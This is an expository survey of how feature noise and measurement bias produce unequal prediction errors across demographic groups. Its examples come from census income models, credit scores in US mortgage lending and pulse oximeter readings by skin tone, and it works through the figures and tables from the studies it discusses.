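The pattern among managers and executives, who made up 12% of the sample, was more suggestive. The model missed 41% of the high-earning women in these jobs and 16% of the high-earning men. In other occupations the gap was smaller, at 54% for women and 46% for men, even though the base rates also differed widely (9% for women and 26% for men). Chen and colleagues suggested that the features may explain more of the variation in pay among male managers than among female managers, in which case finer job categories would help.

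The second dataset contains clinical notes on 25,879 adults in intensive care at a Boston hospital. Chen and colleagues used the notes from the first 48 hours to predict who would die in the hospital. The model had an AUC of 0.81 overall, but its error differed across five self-reported ethnic groups. White patients made up 71% of the sample but did not have the lowest error, so the amount of data on each group cannot fully explain the differences. The differences were larger for some illnesses. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those recorded as "Other", and among cardiac patients it ranged from about 5% to 20%. Training on more records seemed unlikely to improve predictions for the cancer patients, so Chen and colleagues recommended adding features such as laboratory results and more detailed medical histories.

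Base rates could explain part of this too. Across all illnesses, Hispanic patients had the lowest death rate, 10.3%, and "Other" patients the highest, 18.4%. But Black patients had a death rate of 10.9%, close to that of Hispanic patients, and the model's error rate for Black patients with cancer was 25%, twice its error rate for Hispanic patients with cancer. Unless death rates among cancer patients follow a very different pattern, something else must contribute to the difference. It could be chance, because the dataset has only 832 Hispanic patients. In notes about lymphoma, also a cancer, the model's error rate for Hispanic patients was 35%, the highest of any group.

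The cause of unequal error was clearest in the third dataset, 13,244 book reviews whose ratings Chen and colleagues predicted from the text. The average squared error was 0.22 for books by men and 0.36 for books by women, which made up only 18% of the reviews. Adding features reduced both errors but not the gap between them. When Chen and colleagues held the number of reviews of men's books fixed and added reviews of women's books, the error for women's books fell well below the error for men's. The gap therefore came from having too few reviews of women's books rather than from unequal Bayes error. The fitted curves also supported this conclusion, since they approached almost the same limit for both groups. But that limit was only about 0.001, which would mean that a rating can be predicted almost exactly from a review's text. This is hard to believe, and it suggests that such curves can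 badly underestimate Bayes error.

### Later work on the same data

Later researchers returned to Adult and similar datasets with narrower questions, and several of their findings limit what the 2018 results can show.

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied variance by training typically 101 models on resamples of the same data and checking how often they agreed about each person. On the COMPAS data, the models split almost evenly over nearly a quarter of the defendants, so the prediction for those people depended on which model a developer used. Cooper and colleagues then combined the models by majority vote and made no prediction where the models disagreed too much. On almost every benchmark, the groups' error rates were then close to equal without any fairness constraint. Many published gaps in error rates may therefore be due to chance in a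 single training run.

The method refuses to predict for the people whom the features describe worst, so error rates could be equal across groups even if the features were noisier for one group. That group would receive fewer predictions. On the Adult dataset, the error rate was close to 40% among the people the method set aside and 8% among the rest, and it set aside more men than women.

Adult was one of two exceptions to near-equality. Cooper and colleagues report a false negative rate of 11.6% for men and 5.3% for women, and their method reduced the gap from 6.3 points to 4.1. Chen and colleagues had found much higher rates, with the higher one for women. The two sets of figures are consistent if Cooper and colleagues divided the number of missed high earners by everyone in the group instead of by the high earners alone, since 30% of men were high earners and 39% of 30% is about 11.6%.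 If so, most of the gap between men and women on Adult is another effect of base rates.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang et al., 2023) divides disparities into a part due to the data and a part due to how developers build the model. Wang and colleagues use Blackwell's work on informativeness to estimate the highest accuracy any classifier could reach under a given fairness constraint, even with unlimited records. On Adult and COMPAS, the best existing methods already come close to that limit, so better algorithms could improve results only slightly. When one group has a different pattern of missing values, the limit falls and fairness methods become much less effective.

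*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) gives auditors a way to find groups that a model serves badly without choosing the groups in advance. The method sorts people by a characteristic such as age and looks for a point where the average prediction error shifts or the errors become more spread out. In simulations with 500 people, the better of its two versions correctly identified 89% of the shifts in the average and 83% of the changes in spread. Debelak also ran it on Adult, but first added artificial errors for people under 25 and people with very long working hours, so we can learn little from that test about the census data themselves. A wider spread of errors can come from measurement noise, but also from a small training sample or, when the outcome is yes or no, from a base rate closer to one half.

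### When everyone's features are equally noisy

Noise can create a disparity even when it is the same for everybody, if the groups have different distributions of quality. Khani and Liang (2020) prove this in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* for linear predictions with unlimited records and accurate outcome labels.

In their example, quality has mean 1 and variance 0.5 in a lower group, and mean 4 and variance 1 in a higher group. The lower group is twice as large. (The paper states the sizes the other way round, but its results hold only with these sizes.) Everyone's signal is their quality plus noise with variance 1.

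A group-blind rule treats all of them as one population, whose average quality is 2. The variance of quality in that population is 8/3, of which 2/3 is the average variance within the groups and 2 comes from the distance between their means. The slope of the best line is the reliability of the signal in the whole population:

slope = (8/3) / (8/3 + 1) = 8/11

The line passes through the population mean, so the intercept is 2 × (1 − 8/11) = 6/11, and

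estimate = 6/11 + (8/11)s

This rule pulls every estimate toward 2. The average member of the lower group has a quality of 1 and gets an estimate of about 1.27, while the average member of the higher group has a quality of 4 and gets about 3.45. On average, the rule overrates the lower group and underrates the higher one. The difference between these average errors is (1 − slope) times the distance between the group means, or 3/11 × 3 ≈ 0.82. More noise makes the line flatter and the difference larger. The higher group has the larger average error because it has fewer members, so its mean is further from the population mean.

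If the rule may also use group membership, each group gets its own intercept. The intercepts account for the distance between the groups, so only the variance within the groups counts as signal, and the slope drops to (2/3) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.4. The intercepts are 0.6 and 2.4.

| | Group-blind rule | Group-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, lower group | 0.27 too high | 0 |
| Average error, higher group | 0.55 too low | 0 |
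| Average squared error, lower group | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Average squared error, higher group | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Difference between the estimates of two people with the same signal | 0 | 1.8 |

Using group membership makes the estimates more accurate for both groups and right on average for each. But two people with the same quality now get estimates that differ by 1.8 on average, solely because they belong to different groups. With noisy features, a decision-maker has to accept one disparity or the other, and only a less noisy signal reduces both.

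The two rules also respond differently to social change. If the groups become equally able, the difference between their average errors disappears at once under the group-blind rule, although the rule may still overrate or underrate both groups by the same amount. The group-aware rule keeps applying the old difference between the groups until developers retrain it. If they add new data in batches as large as the original dataset, roughly 1/(K + 1) of the disparity remains after K batches.

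Khani and Liang tested the theory by adding the same random noise to every feature except group membership in three public datasets. In data on crime in 1,994 US communities, which they divided by race, the groups differed widely and both kinds of gap grew with the noise. In records of 20,798 law students, 86% of whom were white, noise raised the squared error faster for the minority under a group-blind rule but not under a group-aware one. When they divided these students by sex, noise created no gap, because the men and women had almost identical grades and features. Among 649 secondary school students, noise widened the gap between boys and girls in average error but not in squared error. Leaving out features, which is like adding unlimited noise to them, had broadly similar effects.

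These results fit the theory well, even though real data break several of its assumptions. Because Khani and Liang added the noise themselves, the results don't show how noisy the original features were. They suggest measuring the same feature repeatedly to find out. If people take a test twice and their luck on the two occasions is unrelated, the correlation between the two scores equals the test's reliability. In the running example, that correlation would be 0.8 in the better-measured group and 0.5 in the noisier one. Repeated measurement separates measurement noise from the other sources of Bayes error, but Adult doesn't allow this check because it records each feature only once.

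### Newer census data

In a broader comparison, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026, *Maximin Relative Improvement*) used the 2018 American Community Survey, a large annual census survey, to predict the incomes of full-time workers in all 50 states. They grouped workers by sex and, separately, by race, and predicted income from one feature at a time, which gave 400 combinations of state, grouping and feature. For each group, they measured how much better a linear model fitted to that group predicted income than using the overall average for everyone. They divided the improvement for men by that for women, and the improvement for white workers by that for non-white workers.

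The ratio of the two groups' scope for improvement ranged from 0.04 to 3.48, with a median of 0.80. Their scope was roughly equal (a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25) in only 27% of the combinations. In 26%, one group had more than twice as much scope as the other.

| Feature | Median ratio, men to women | States beyond a factor of two | Median ratio, white to non-white | States beyond a factor of two |
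|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.32 | 2% | 0.61 | 34% |
| Education | 0.88 | 4% | 0.69 | 12% |
| Marital status | 1.62 | 14% | 0.53 | 50% |
| Householder status | 1.01 | 6% | 0.30 | 86% |

In California, marital status improved predictions almost twice as much for men as for women. Han and colleagues cite a plausible explanation from earlier research, which found that marriage is associated with higher wages mainly for men. The racial differences are larger and mostly in an unexpected direction. In the median state, all four features could improve predictions more for non-white workers, whereas Aigner and Cain had assumed that employers' indicators are less reliable for Black workers.

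The choice of starting point probably explains part of this. The overall average is already a fairly good prediction for a large group, because that group largely determines it. A small group with lower pay starts with a large error, and a model fitted to it removes much of that error through its intercept alone. For example, if 90% of workers are white, the white average is nine times closer to the overall average than the non-white average is. With a feature that is useless for both groups, white workers then have only 1/81 as much scope for improvement in squared error, a ratio of about 0.01. This effect should be strongest for features that predict little, which may be why householder status produced the most extreme ratios. The ratio also leaves out the error that remains after the improvement, so it does not measure Bayes error, let alone measurement noise.

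Using all four features together brought the groups closer in some states but not in others. The ratio for race was 1.14 in California, 1.71 in Hawaii and 0.32 in North Dakota.

Unequal scope for improvement matters when both groups have to share one model. In North Dakota, age offered about ten times as much scope for non-white workers as for white workers. Han and colleagues tried a common fairness rule that minimizes the larger of the two groups' shortfalls from their own best model. It gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and left white workers worse off than if the model had predicted the average for everyone. Han and colleagues propose equalizing the share of possible improvement instead, which gave each group 57%. This prevents a group with little to gain from being made worse off to help a group with more to gain. But the possible improvement depends on the available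 features. If one group's features are so noisy that even its best model barely beats predicting the average, a tiny improvement counts as complete success.

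## Observation of lending: credit scores in the US mortgage market

Unequal noise is easier to observe in mortgage lending than in census data, because lenders use credit scores to make real decisions and borrowers' later payments show how accurate those scores were. In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), the economists Blattner and Nelson tested whether credit scores predict default less accurately for minority and low-income applicants in the United States, and estimated how many fewer mortgages these applicants receive as a result.

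A credit score condenses a person's history of borrowing and repaying into one number. Blattner and Nelson obtained records from 2009 to 2017 on about 50 million people from TransUnion, a company that collects such histories. They studied VantageScore 3.0, a competitor of the better-known FICO scores, and linked the records to property deeds, information about lenders and a marketing database. They inferred ethnicity from people's names and addresses, and defined low-income applicants as the quarter with the lowest estimated incomes.

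Blattner and Nelson counted a mortgage lender's check of someone's credit file as an application. If no new mortgage appeared within the next three quarters, they counted the application as rejected, although some of these people had probably just changed their minds.

### Applicants who never got a loan

Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage, but leaving rejected applicants out would test the credit score only on people lenders already thought safe. Blattner and Nelson therefore checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity credit line in the two years after applying. About 91% of the rejected applicants had some kind of credit in that period and so could be checked.

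For approved applicants, researchers can see both mortgage defaults and defaults on other debts. Of those who fell behind on other debts, 42% also fell behind on the mortgage, compared with 4% of the rest. But only 35% of those who fell behind on the mortgage had also fallen behind on other debts. The published counts imply a correlation of about 0.35, so Stanford's AI institute, HAI, overstates the link when its summary of the study says the two kinds of default correlate very closely.

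This weakness matters less because companies design credit scores to predict serious delinquency in general, not only on mortgages. The substitute also matched mortgage defaults at least as well for minority and low-income applicants as for others, so it probably did not create the differences in accuracy. Blattner and Nelson reached a similar conclusion when they estimated rejected applicants' mortgage defaults from the pattern among approved applicants. That estimate assumes the same pattern holds for rejected applicants, which nobody can verify.

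### How much less accurate the scores are

Blattner and Nelson's main measure is the AUC, the probability that the credit score ranks a random person who repays above a random person who defaults. It was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 7% lower, at 0.805, for minority applicants. It was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 9% lower, at 0.787, for low-income applicants. These percentages understate the gaps because a score that ranked people at random would still have an AUC of 0.5. The AUC's margin above 0.5 was 16% smaller for minority applicants and 22% smaller for low-income applicants.

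R², the share of variation that a straight line explains, was 18% lower for minority applicants and 16% lower for low-income applicants. The line was fitted to the average default rate at each score, so these figures measure how well the score tracks average risk, not how well it predicts whether one person will default.

The line was also flatter for the disadvantaged groups, as the theory of noise predicts. An extra 100 points cut the odds of default by about 78% for non-minority applicants but only 63% for minority applicants. The same score can therefore mean a different risk in each group. Blattner and Nelson show in simulations that noise alone can produce such differences if the groups differ in their underlying risk, though researchers have often read them as evidence that scores are biased for or against minorities.

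### Why the scores are less accurate

A score might fit minority applicants badly because its developers trained it mostly on other people, or because US law keeps ethnicity out of credit models. If so, a different algorithm would help. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit file. They then trained separate models for each group and a shared model that gave both groups equal weight. The table shows the AUCs for their most accurate method, which combines many decision trees.

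| | Non-minority | Minority | Gap | Higher income | Low income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore 3.0 | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 | 0.830 | 0.744 | 0.086 |
| One model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 | 0.891 | 0.814 | 0.077 |
| Separate models | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 | 0.888 | 0.814 | 0.074 |
| One model, equal weights | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 | 0.888 | 0.812 | 0.076 |

Using separate models for each group or giving the groups equal weight made almost no difference. The separate models used similar information in similar ways, so a shared model loses little by ignoring group membership. Better algorithms still help, and the new model was more accurate for minority applicants than VantageScore was for other applicants. But it improved predictions for both groups and closed only about a seventh of the gap in accuracy between them.

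The contents of the files explained more. Scores are less accurate for people with thin files, which record few accounts or only a few years of borrowing. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen. It was also lower for people who had never had a mortgage, and for people with a serious default on file (0.72, compared with 0.82 for people with no default). All three kinds of file are more common among minority and low-income applicants.

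To measure the combined effect, Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine categories by file thickness, whether the file included a mortgage, and past defaults. Differences in how the groups were spread across these categories explained 46% of the AUC gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants. Minority applicants were over twice as likely as others to have a thin file with a serious default (24% and 11%), and less than half as likely to have a thick file with a mortgage and no defaults. They were no more likely to have a thin file without defaults (14% and 15%), so "thin files" is a slightly misleading name for this result.

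The rest of the gap was mostly among people with no default on file, which means the score was worse at predicting a minority or low-income borrower's first default. One possible reason is missing data, since payday lenders often do not report to the main credit bureaus. Blattner and Nelson added payday-loan records to their models, but the gap stayed the same.

Another possibility is that default itself is harder to predict in these groups because their incomes are less stable. In that case the remaining gap is not measurement noise, and fuller credit files would not remove it. Blattner and Nelson gave this explanation more weight in a June 2021 revision. Their evidence is thin. They found that first defaults were more common among minority and low-income borrowers, but more common events are not necessarily harder to predict. They also say that data they did not have, such as bank account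 cash flows, might still help.

### From noisy scores to loan decisions

A gap in AUC does not show how many people lose loans. To estimate that, Blattner and Nelson built a version of the normal model in which the lender sees two signals. One is the credit score, s₁, and the other, s₂, stands for everything else the lender knows, such as the applicant's income, other debts and down payment. Quality is the logarithm of the odds that the applicant will repay. The lender's estimate is

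estimate = (h₀μ + h₁s₁ + h₂s₂) / (h₀ + h₁ + h₂)

where μ is the group's average quality, h₀ is one divided by the variance of quality, and h₁ and h₂ are one divided by the noise variance of each signal. A noisier score has a smaller h₁, so it gets less weight.

The researchers could not observe the noise directly, so they looked for noise levels that reproduced patterns in the data. A flatter line between scores and defaults indicates a noisier score. Comparing average borrowers with marginal ones, whom lenders only just approve, indicates how much information lenders have in total. If lenders knew nothing about applicants, marginal borrowers would be no riskier than the rest.

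Finding the marginal borrowers required a natural experiment. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, regulators regularly examine whether banks lend enough in poorer neighborhoods, and banks approve more loans there around the time of an examination. The dates follow a fixed schedule largely unrelated to local conditions. Blattner and Nelson compared banks facing an examination with banks in the same place at the same time that were not. If an examination leads to ten extra loans and three extra defaults, the marginal default rate is 30%.

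The estimated marginal default rates were 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for non-minority borrowers, compared with average rates of 5.5% and 4.2%. These estimates show no sign that lenders held minority borrowers to a stricter standard out of dislike, which would have made marginal minority borrowers default less often than other marginal borrowers.

In the fitted model, the standard deviation of the score's noise was 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for others. Real differences in risk between applicants are much larger than the noise, so the score's estimated reliability is still about 0.87 for minority applicants, compared with 0.98 for non-minority applicants. It is about 0.90 for low-income applicants and 0.99 for higher-income applicants. The low-income figure is lower mainly because low-income applicants differ less in risk, which makes them harder to rank even with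 an equally precise score.

Blattner and Nelson then simulated lending with the score's noise variance for each disadvantaged group reduced to that of the comparison group.

| | Non-minority | Minority | Minority, equal noise | Higher income | Low income | Low income, equal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 54.5% | 37.4% | 45.4% | 53.5% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Approved applicants who were too risky | 2.7% | 14.1% | 6.0% | 2.8% | 9.9% | 8.6% |
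| Rejected applicants who were safe enough | 3.2% | 9.7% | 5.1% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 5.5% |

(The original table seems to swap the two error rows in the simulated cases. The rates for non-minority applicants trade places there, although nothing about those applicants has changed. The figures above undo the swap, which also makes them fit the model's other estimates.)

Equal noise cuts the approval gap between minority and non-minority applicants nearly in half, from 17.1 percentage points to 9.1. The gap between low-income and higher-income applicants shrinks only from 17.8 points to 17.0. The halving therefore applies only to minorities, although the paper's abstract says that equal precision can roughly halve approval disparities "for disadvantaged groups".

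### Why less noise raises minority approvals

In Blattner and Nelson's data, only 37% of minority applicants get a loan, which places the threshold above the minority mean. In the theory, noise helps a group only when the threshold is below the group's mean, so here it hurts minority applicants. This result can seem to conflict with the theory because lenders approve most people who complete an ordinary mortgage application, which suggests a low threshold.

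This explains the direction of the effect but not its size. In the model with the original noise, about 38% of minority applicants are safe enough for a loan, and 37% get one. Even a perfect score would therefore raise approvals by less than one point if the threshold stayed the same. After the simulation, about 45% of minority applicants count as safe enough, although nobody's risk has changed. The threshold must have fallen, which accounts for at least seven of the eight points.

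The threshold falls because the model assumes perfect competition, which leaves lenders with no profit. With better scores, lenders avoid more of the applicants who would default, so they would profit from the group at the old threshold. Competition makes them approve riskier applicants from the same group until that profit is gone. The model's estimates imply that the highest acceptable chance of default for minority applicants rises from roughly 9% to 17%.

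Part of that change makes sense even for a lender that judges each loan separately, because uncertainty raises expected defaults. An applicant with known odds of 10 to 1 in favor of repaying has a 9% chance of default. If the odds are equally likely to be 40 to 1 or 2.5 to 1, the average log-odds are the same but the chance of default is 16%. A lender with more precise information can therefore accept a lower estimate at the same expected loss. But real lenders might keep some of the savings as profit or pass them on through lower interest rates, which the model holds fixed. The eight points are better read as what could happen in a very competitive market than as a forecast.

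The result also depends on which applicants the researchers counted as rejected. If many of them had instead changed their minds, lenders may approve more than half of minority applicants. The threshold would then be below the group's mean, and less noise would slightly reduce approvals unless lenders also lowered the threshold.

### Doubts about the estimates

The inferred ethnicities contain many errors. Blattner and Nelson compared them with what borrowers had told their lenders, for a large sample of approved loans. Almost 40% of the borrowers who described themselves as Black or Hispanic had been classified as non-minority, and about 4% of white borrowers had been classified as minority. Random errors of this kind would make the groups look more alike and hide part of the true gap. Consistent with this, *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* (2025) finds larger racial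 differences in credit scores than earlier studies that guessed race from zip codes. But the errors are not random, because people with distinctive names who live in segregated neighborhoods are easier to classify, and they may have unusual credit histories.

When Blattner and Nelson used borrowers' own descriptions of their ethnicity, the minority AUC gap fell from 7% to 3%. They attribute the drop to the sample, which had to exclude rejected applicants, and report that gaps are usually smaller among approved applicants. This may be right, but the low-income gap grew from 9% to 11% in the same check. The 7% estimate of the minority gap is therefore less certain than it first appears, and the low-income gap seems better supported.

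The main analysis also puts all minorities into one category. According to *The Determinants of Credit Access*, the median credit score is 604 for Black Americans, 671 for Hispanic Americans, 743 for white Americans and 768 for Asian Americans. A single accuracy figure for all minorities could also hide large differences among them.

The structural model is less well supported than the AUC comparisons. It assumes that quality and noise follow normal distributions, but real credit scores include more extreme values, which Blattner and Nelson had to trim to fit the model. Their estimates imply that over 60% of non-minority applicants have a chance of default either below 5% or above 95%. These probabilities seem too extreme, given how much default depends on bad luck such as losing a job or falling ill.

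The natural experiment is imprecise as well. The marginal default rate for minority borrowers exceeds the average rate by only 1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.6 points on the marginal rate. The data are compatible with marginal borrowers being much riskier than average or no riskier, and the model relies on this difference to measure how much lenders know. The figures also come from refinancing loans in poorer neighborhoods, and borrowers elsewhere may differ. Still, the fitted model implies AUC gaps of 5% for minority and 10% for low-income applicants, close to the 7% and 9% measured directly. This agreement supports the finding that scores are noisier for these groups more than it supports the estimate of how many loans they lose.

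### How rejection keeps files thin

The noise can also perpetuate itself. A lender who cannot tell whether an applicant with a thin file is a good risk may reject the application. The applicant then builds no record of repaying that loan, so the next lender sees much the same file. An equally reliable applicant who gets the first loan has a fuller file by the second application. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis", borrowing the economic term for lasting effects of temporary causes. Past exclusion from credit can make today's scores noisier even if every lender now uses them without prejudice.

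Blattner and Nelson did not follow people over time to see how often this happens. In their data, scores are more accurate for files with more accounts and longer histories, which the argument depends on. Having a mortgage seems to matter less in itself. Among people with thick files and no defaults, the AUC was about the same with a mortgage (0.82 for non-minority and 0.79 for minority applicants) as without one (0.84 and 0.79). A credit card or car loan might therefore do as much to break the cycle, and lenders risk less money on those.

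### Newer scores and new kinds of data

During the study, most mortgage lenders relied on a score other than VantageScore 3.0. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, used older FICO scores for nearly 20 years. In 2022 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, approved two replacements, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T. According to the ABA Banking Journal, the agency said the new scores would improve accuracy by including rent, utility and phone payments when available.

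MBA NewsLink's *Breaking Advocacy Update* describes an initial rollout of VantageScore 4.0 to 21 lenders, announced in April 2026. *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) reports that by September all lenders that sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could use the score, and that 37% of that month's conventional applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting system included it. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, will accept both scores from January 2027. Some in the industry expect slower progress, including a veteran of 44 years cited in *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules* (Once, 2026), who expects VantageScore to take a long time to become standard.

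Supporters of the new credit scores mostly promise wider access and lower prices. In The MortgagePoint's *FHA, Fannie & Freddie to Begin Accepting New Credit Score Models* (2026), Scott Turner, the US housing secretary, says he expects the scores to help creditworthy borrowers whom older systems overlooked. FICO claims that lenders using FICO 10T could approve 5% more mortgages without taking more risk. If so, the score must rank applicants better overall, but the extra approvals could go mostly to people who already had extensive credit files.

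*Once* quotes a September interview in which Desmond Smith, an executive at the lender United Wholesale Mortgage, described borrowers with a FICO score of around 642 and a VantageScore of 708, who save thousands of dollars as a result. Ali Ault, a loan originator, said that people with thick credit files, like herself, can get a lower score from VantageScore 4.0 than from the older FICO model. These remarks show that the choice of score matters to borrowers, but they don't show which score is right, because a score can rise without becoming more accurate.

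Letting lenders choose between scores could introduce a new error. Suppose two scores have independent errors of the same size and a lender uses whichever is higher. With the noise levels of the running example, this raises the average score by 0.28 in the better-measured group and 0.56 in the noisier one. The noisier group benefits from measurement bias, not from better information. In practice the increases would be smaller, because both scores draw on the same credit files and share many of their errors. Averaging the two scores would reduce the noise instead.

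Both new scores use trended data, which track how a borrower's balances change over time. The 219 facts in Blattner and Nelson's models already included changes in debt over time, and the accuracy gap remained. People with few accounts also have few balances to track. Rent looks more promising because many people with thin files pay it every month, but a score can include it only if somebody reports it. If landlords report only good payment records, a lender cannot tell whether a missing record means missed payments or a landlord who reports nothing. Bank-account data could cover more people and would show how stable their incomes are, which might help predict a first default.

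The claims about approvals and prices do not show whether the new scores are less noisy for minority and low-income applicants. An independent test would compare each score's AUC by group for the same people. In July 2026, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released part of the necessary data, historical scores from both models (Nunes, 2026, *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac release FICO 10T credit score data*). But these records cover only loans that the two companies bought, so they omit rejected applicants, among whom better information could change the most decisions.

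## Observation of medicine: oxygen sensors and health records

Researchers can measure the noise in pulse oximeter readings much more directly than the noise in credit scores, which Blattner and Nelson had to infer from patterns of default because lenders never see how reliable a borrower is. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. A blood sample drawn within a few minutes gives an accurate figure for comparison, so researchers can calculate the average error and the spread of the errors separately. For patients with dark skin, the readings are usually too high on average, which is measurement bias, and in several large studies the errors also vary more, which is noise.

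Many decisions depend on whether the oximeter reading falls below a fixed threshold, which makes the oximeter a classifier with a single feature. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli, 2022) mentions advice that people with COVID-19 should go to an emergency department only if their reading was below 90%.

### How the sensor works

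The oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger. Hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs the two colors in different proportions depending on whether it is carrying oxygen. Each heartbeat pushes fresh arterial blood into the finger, so the absorption pulses. Skin, bone and veins absorb a roughly steady amount, which lets the device pick out the arterial blood, although the pulsing part is only 2% to 5% of the total. The device then computes a ratio of ratios:

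R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

A stored table converts R into the percentage of hemoglobin that carries oxygen. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* (Al-Halawani, Charlton and colleagues, 2023) explains that manufacturers build this table by lowering the oxygen that healthy volunteers breathe while measuring both R and the oxygen in their arterial blood. Manufacturers cannot safely lower volunteers' oxygen saturation below about 70%, so they extrapolate the table's values below that level.

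The table is accurate only if R means the same thing in everyone. But melanin, the skin's pigment, absorbs light and affects the path light takes through the finger. If few of the volunteers had dark skin, the table can be biased, meaning systematically wrong, for people who do. Patwari and colleagues point out that melanin also makes readings noisier. It blocks red light in particular, so less red light reaches the detector and random fluctuations make up more of the signal.

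### Checking the readings against arterial blood

The largest gap in noise is among patients under anesthesia. *Self-reported Race/Ethnicity and Intraoperative Occult Hypoxemia* (Burnett, Stannard and colleagues, 2022) compared about 151,000 oximeter readings with arterial blood samples. Al-Halawani and colleagues list the errors (mean ± standard deviation) as −0.2 ± 6.3 percentage points for white patients and +0.6 ± 9.1 for Black patients. The means differ by less than one point, but the variance is about twice as large for Black patients.

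The balance is different in Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues (2022), *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of 30,039 pairs of readings taken outside intensive care in US veterans' hospitals. The average error was 2.3 points for white patients and 4.0 for Black patients, with standard deviations of 6.6 and 7.3. When the oximeter read 92% or more, which would reassure most clinicians, the true level was below 88% in 15.6% of cases for white patients and 19.6% for Black patients. Doctors call this occult hypoxemia. These rates probably overstate how common it is among all inpatients, because they come from patients whose doctors had ordered a blood test, often presumably because something seemed wrong.

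Other studies have found almost every combination of bias and noise. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 2021) reports unequal noise but almost equal bias. When the oximeter read 88%, the median true level was 90.1% for Black patients and 90.0% for white patients, but the middle half of the true levels spanned 10.1 points for Black patients and 9.1 for white patients. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* reports unequal bias but equal noise, with average errors of 4.3 points for Black children and 3.5 for white children and a standard deviation of 5.0 for both. In *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory test of one manufacturer's devices, the two groups differed very little in bias or noise, with standard deviations of 1.40 for Black volunteers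 and 1.35 for white volunteers.

Those laboratory figures are about a fifth of the ones from surgery. Most of the spread in hospitals must therefore come from conditions there, such as poor circulation, movement, and changes in the patient's oxygen between the reading and the blood sample. Some of the difference between the groups could come from these changes in oxygen, which are not sensor error.

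*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (Parr, Beech and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 15 studies of 207,464 hospital patients and estimated that hidden low oxygen was 67% more common among Black patients than among white patients (confidence interval 47% to 90%). The pooled standard deviation of the oximeter errors was 4.5 points for Black patients and 3.8 for white patients, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. The evidence that oximeters miss low oxygen more often in Black patients is therefore much stronger than the evidence that unequal noise is the reason.

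Most of these studies sort patients by race, which is a rough guide to skin color. In *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures*, Tekwe, Oladuti and colleagues (2026) used skin tone instead, in an illustrative analysis of OpenOximetry project data. The oximeter read 90% or more while the true level was below 90% in 18.9% of observations of people with dark skin, 6.2% with medium skin and 6.6% with light skin. The gap between medium and dark skin suggests that broad racial categories can hide much of the problem. However, *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*, which graded the skin color of 579 patients at one hospital, found no clinically significant link between skin color and error.

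A sensor biased toward high readings misses more cases of low oxygen but raises fewer false alarms, whereas a noisier sensor tends to make both errors more often. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five fingertip models on critically ill adults in 24 intensive care units. England's National Health Service had given these models to COVID-19 patients for home use. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the devices missed low oxygen up to 35 percentage points more often in patients with darker skin, but gave them fewer false alarms. This pattern suggests that bias was a larger problem than noise in these models.

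### Why subtracting the average error is not enough

If an oxygen sensor reads two points too high for a group, the obvious correction is to subtract two points. Patwari and colleagues tested this idea on 218,000 pairs of readings from 208 US hospitals. The average error was 2.6 points for Black patients and 1.6 for white patients. Errors of more than 10 points occurred in 8.1% of readings for Black patients and 4.9% for white patients.

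An oximeter can be used as an alarm for true oxygen levels below 88%. Set to sound at readings of 88% or less, it caught 30% of low-oxygen cases among white patients and gave false alarms in 2.5% of the other cases. For Black patients, it caught only 22% and gave false alarms in 2.8%. Raising the threshold by two points for Black patients, which is equivalent to subtracting two points from their readings, increased detection to 29.4% but also increased false alarms to 4.0%. No threshold for Black patients matched both rates for white patients. For Asian patients, a one-point shift came close to matching both, although there were far fewer data.

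A small calculation shows why. Suppose a nurse acts whenever the reading is below 92%, and the errors follow bell curves with the averages and standard deviations from the surgical study. One patient has a true level of 86% and needs help, and another has a true level of 96% and does not. (Real readings cannot exceed 100%, so the bell curve is only an approximation.)

| | Chance of missing the patient at 86% | Chance of a false alarm for the patient at 96% |
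|---|---|---|
| White, raw reading | 16% | 27% |
| Black, raw reading | 28% | 31% |
| White, average error subtracted | 17% | 26% |
| Black, average error subtracted | 25% | 33% |
| Black, average error subtracted, threshold raised to 94.7% | 17% | 44% |

Subtracting each group's average error centers both groups' errors on zero, but the errors for Black patients still spread more widely, so more of them are large enough to move a reading across the threshold. The gap in missed cases shrinks only from 11 points to 8. A higher threshold for Black patients can close the gap but causes many more false alarms.

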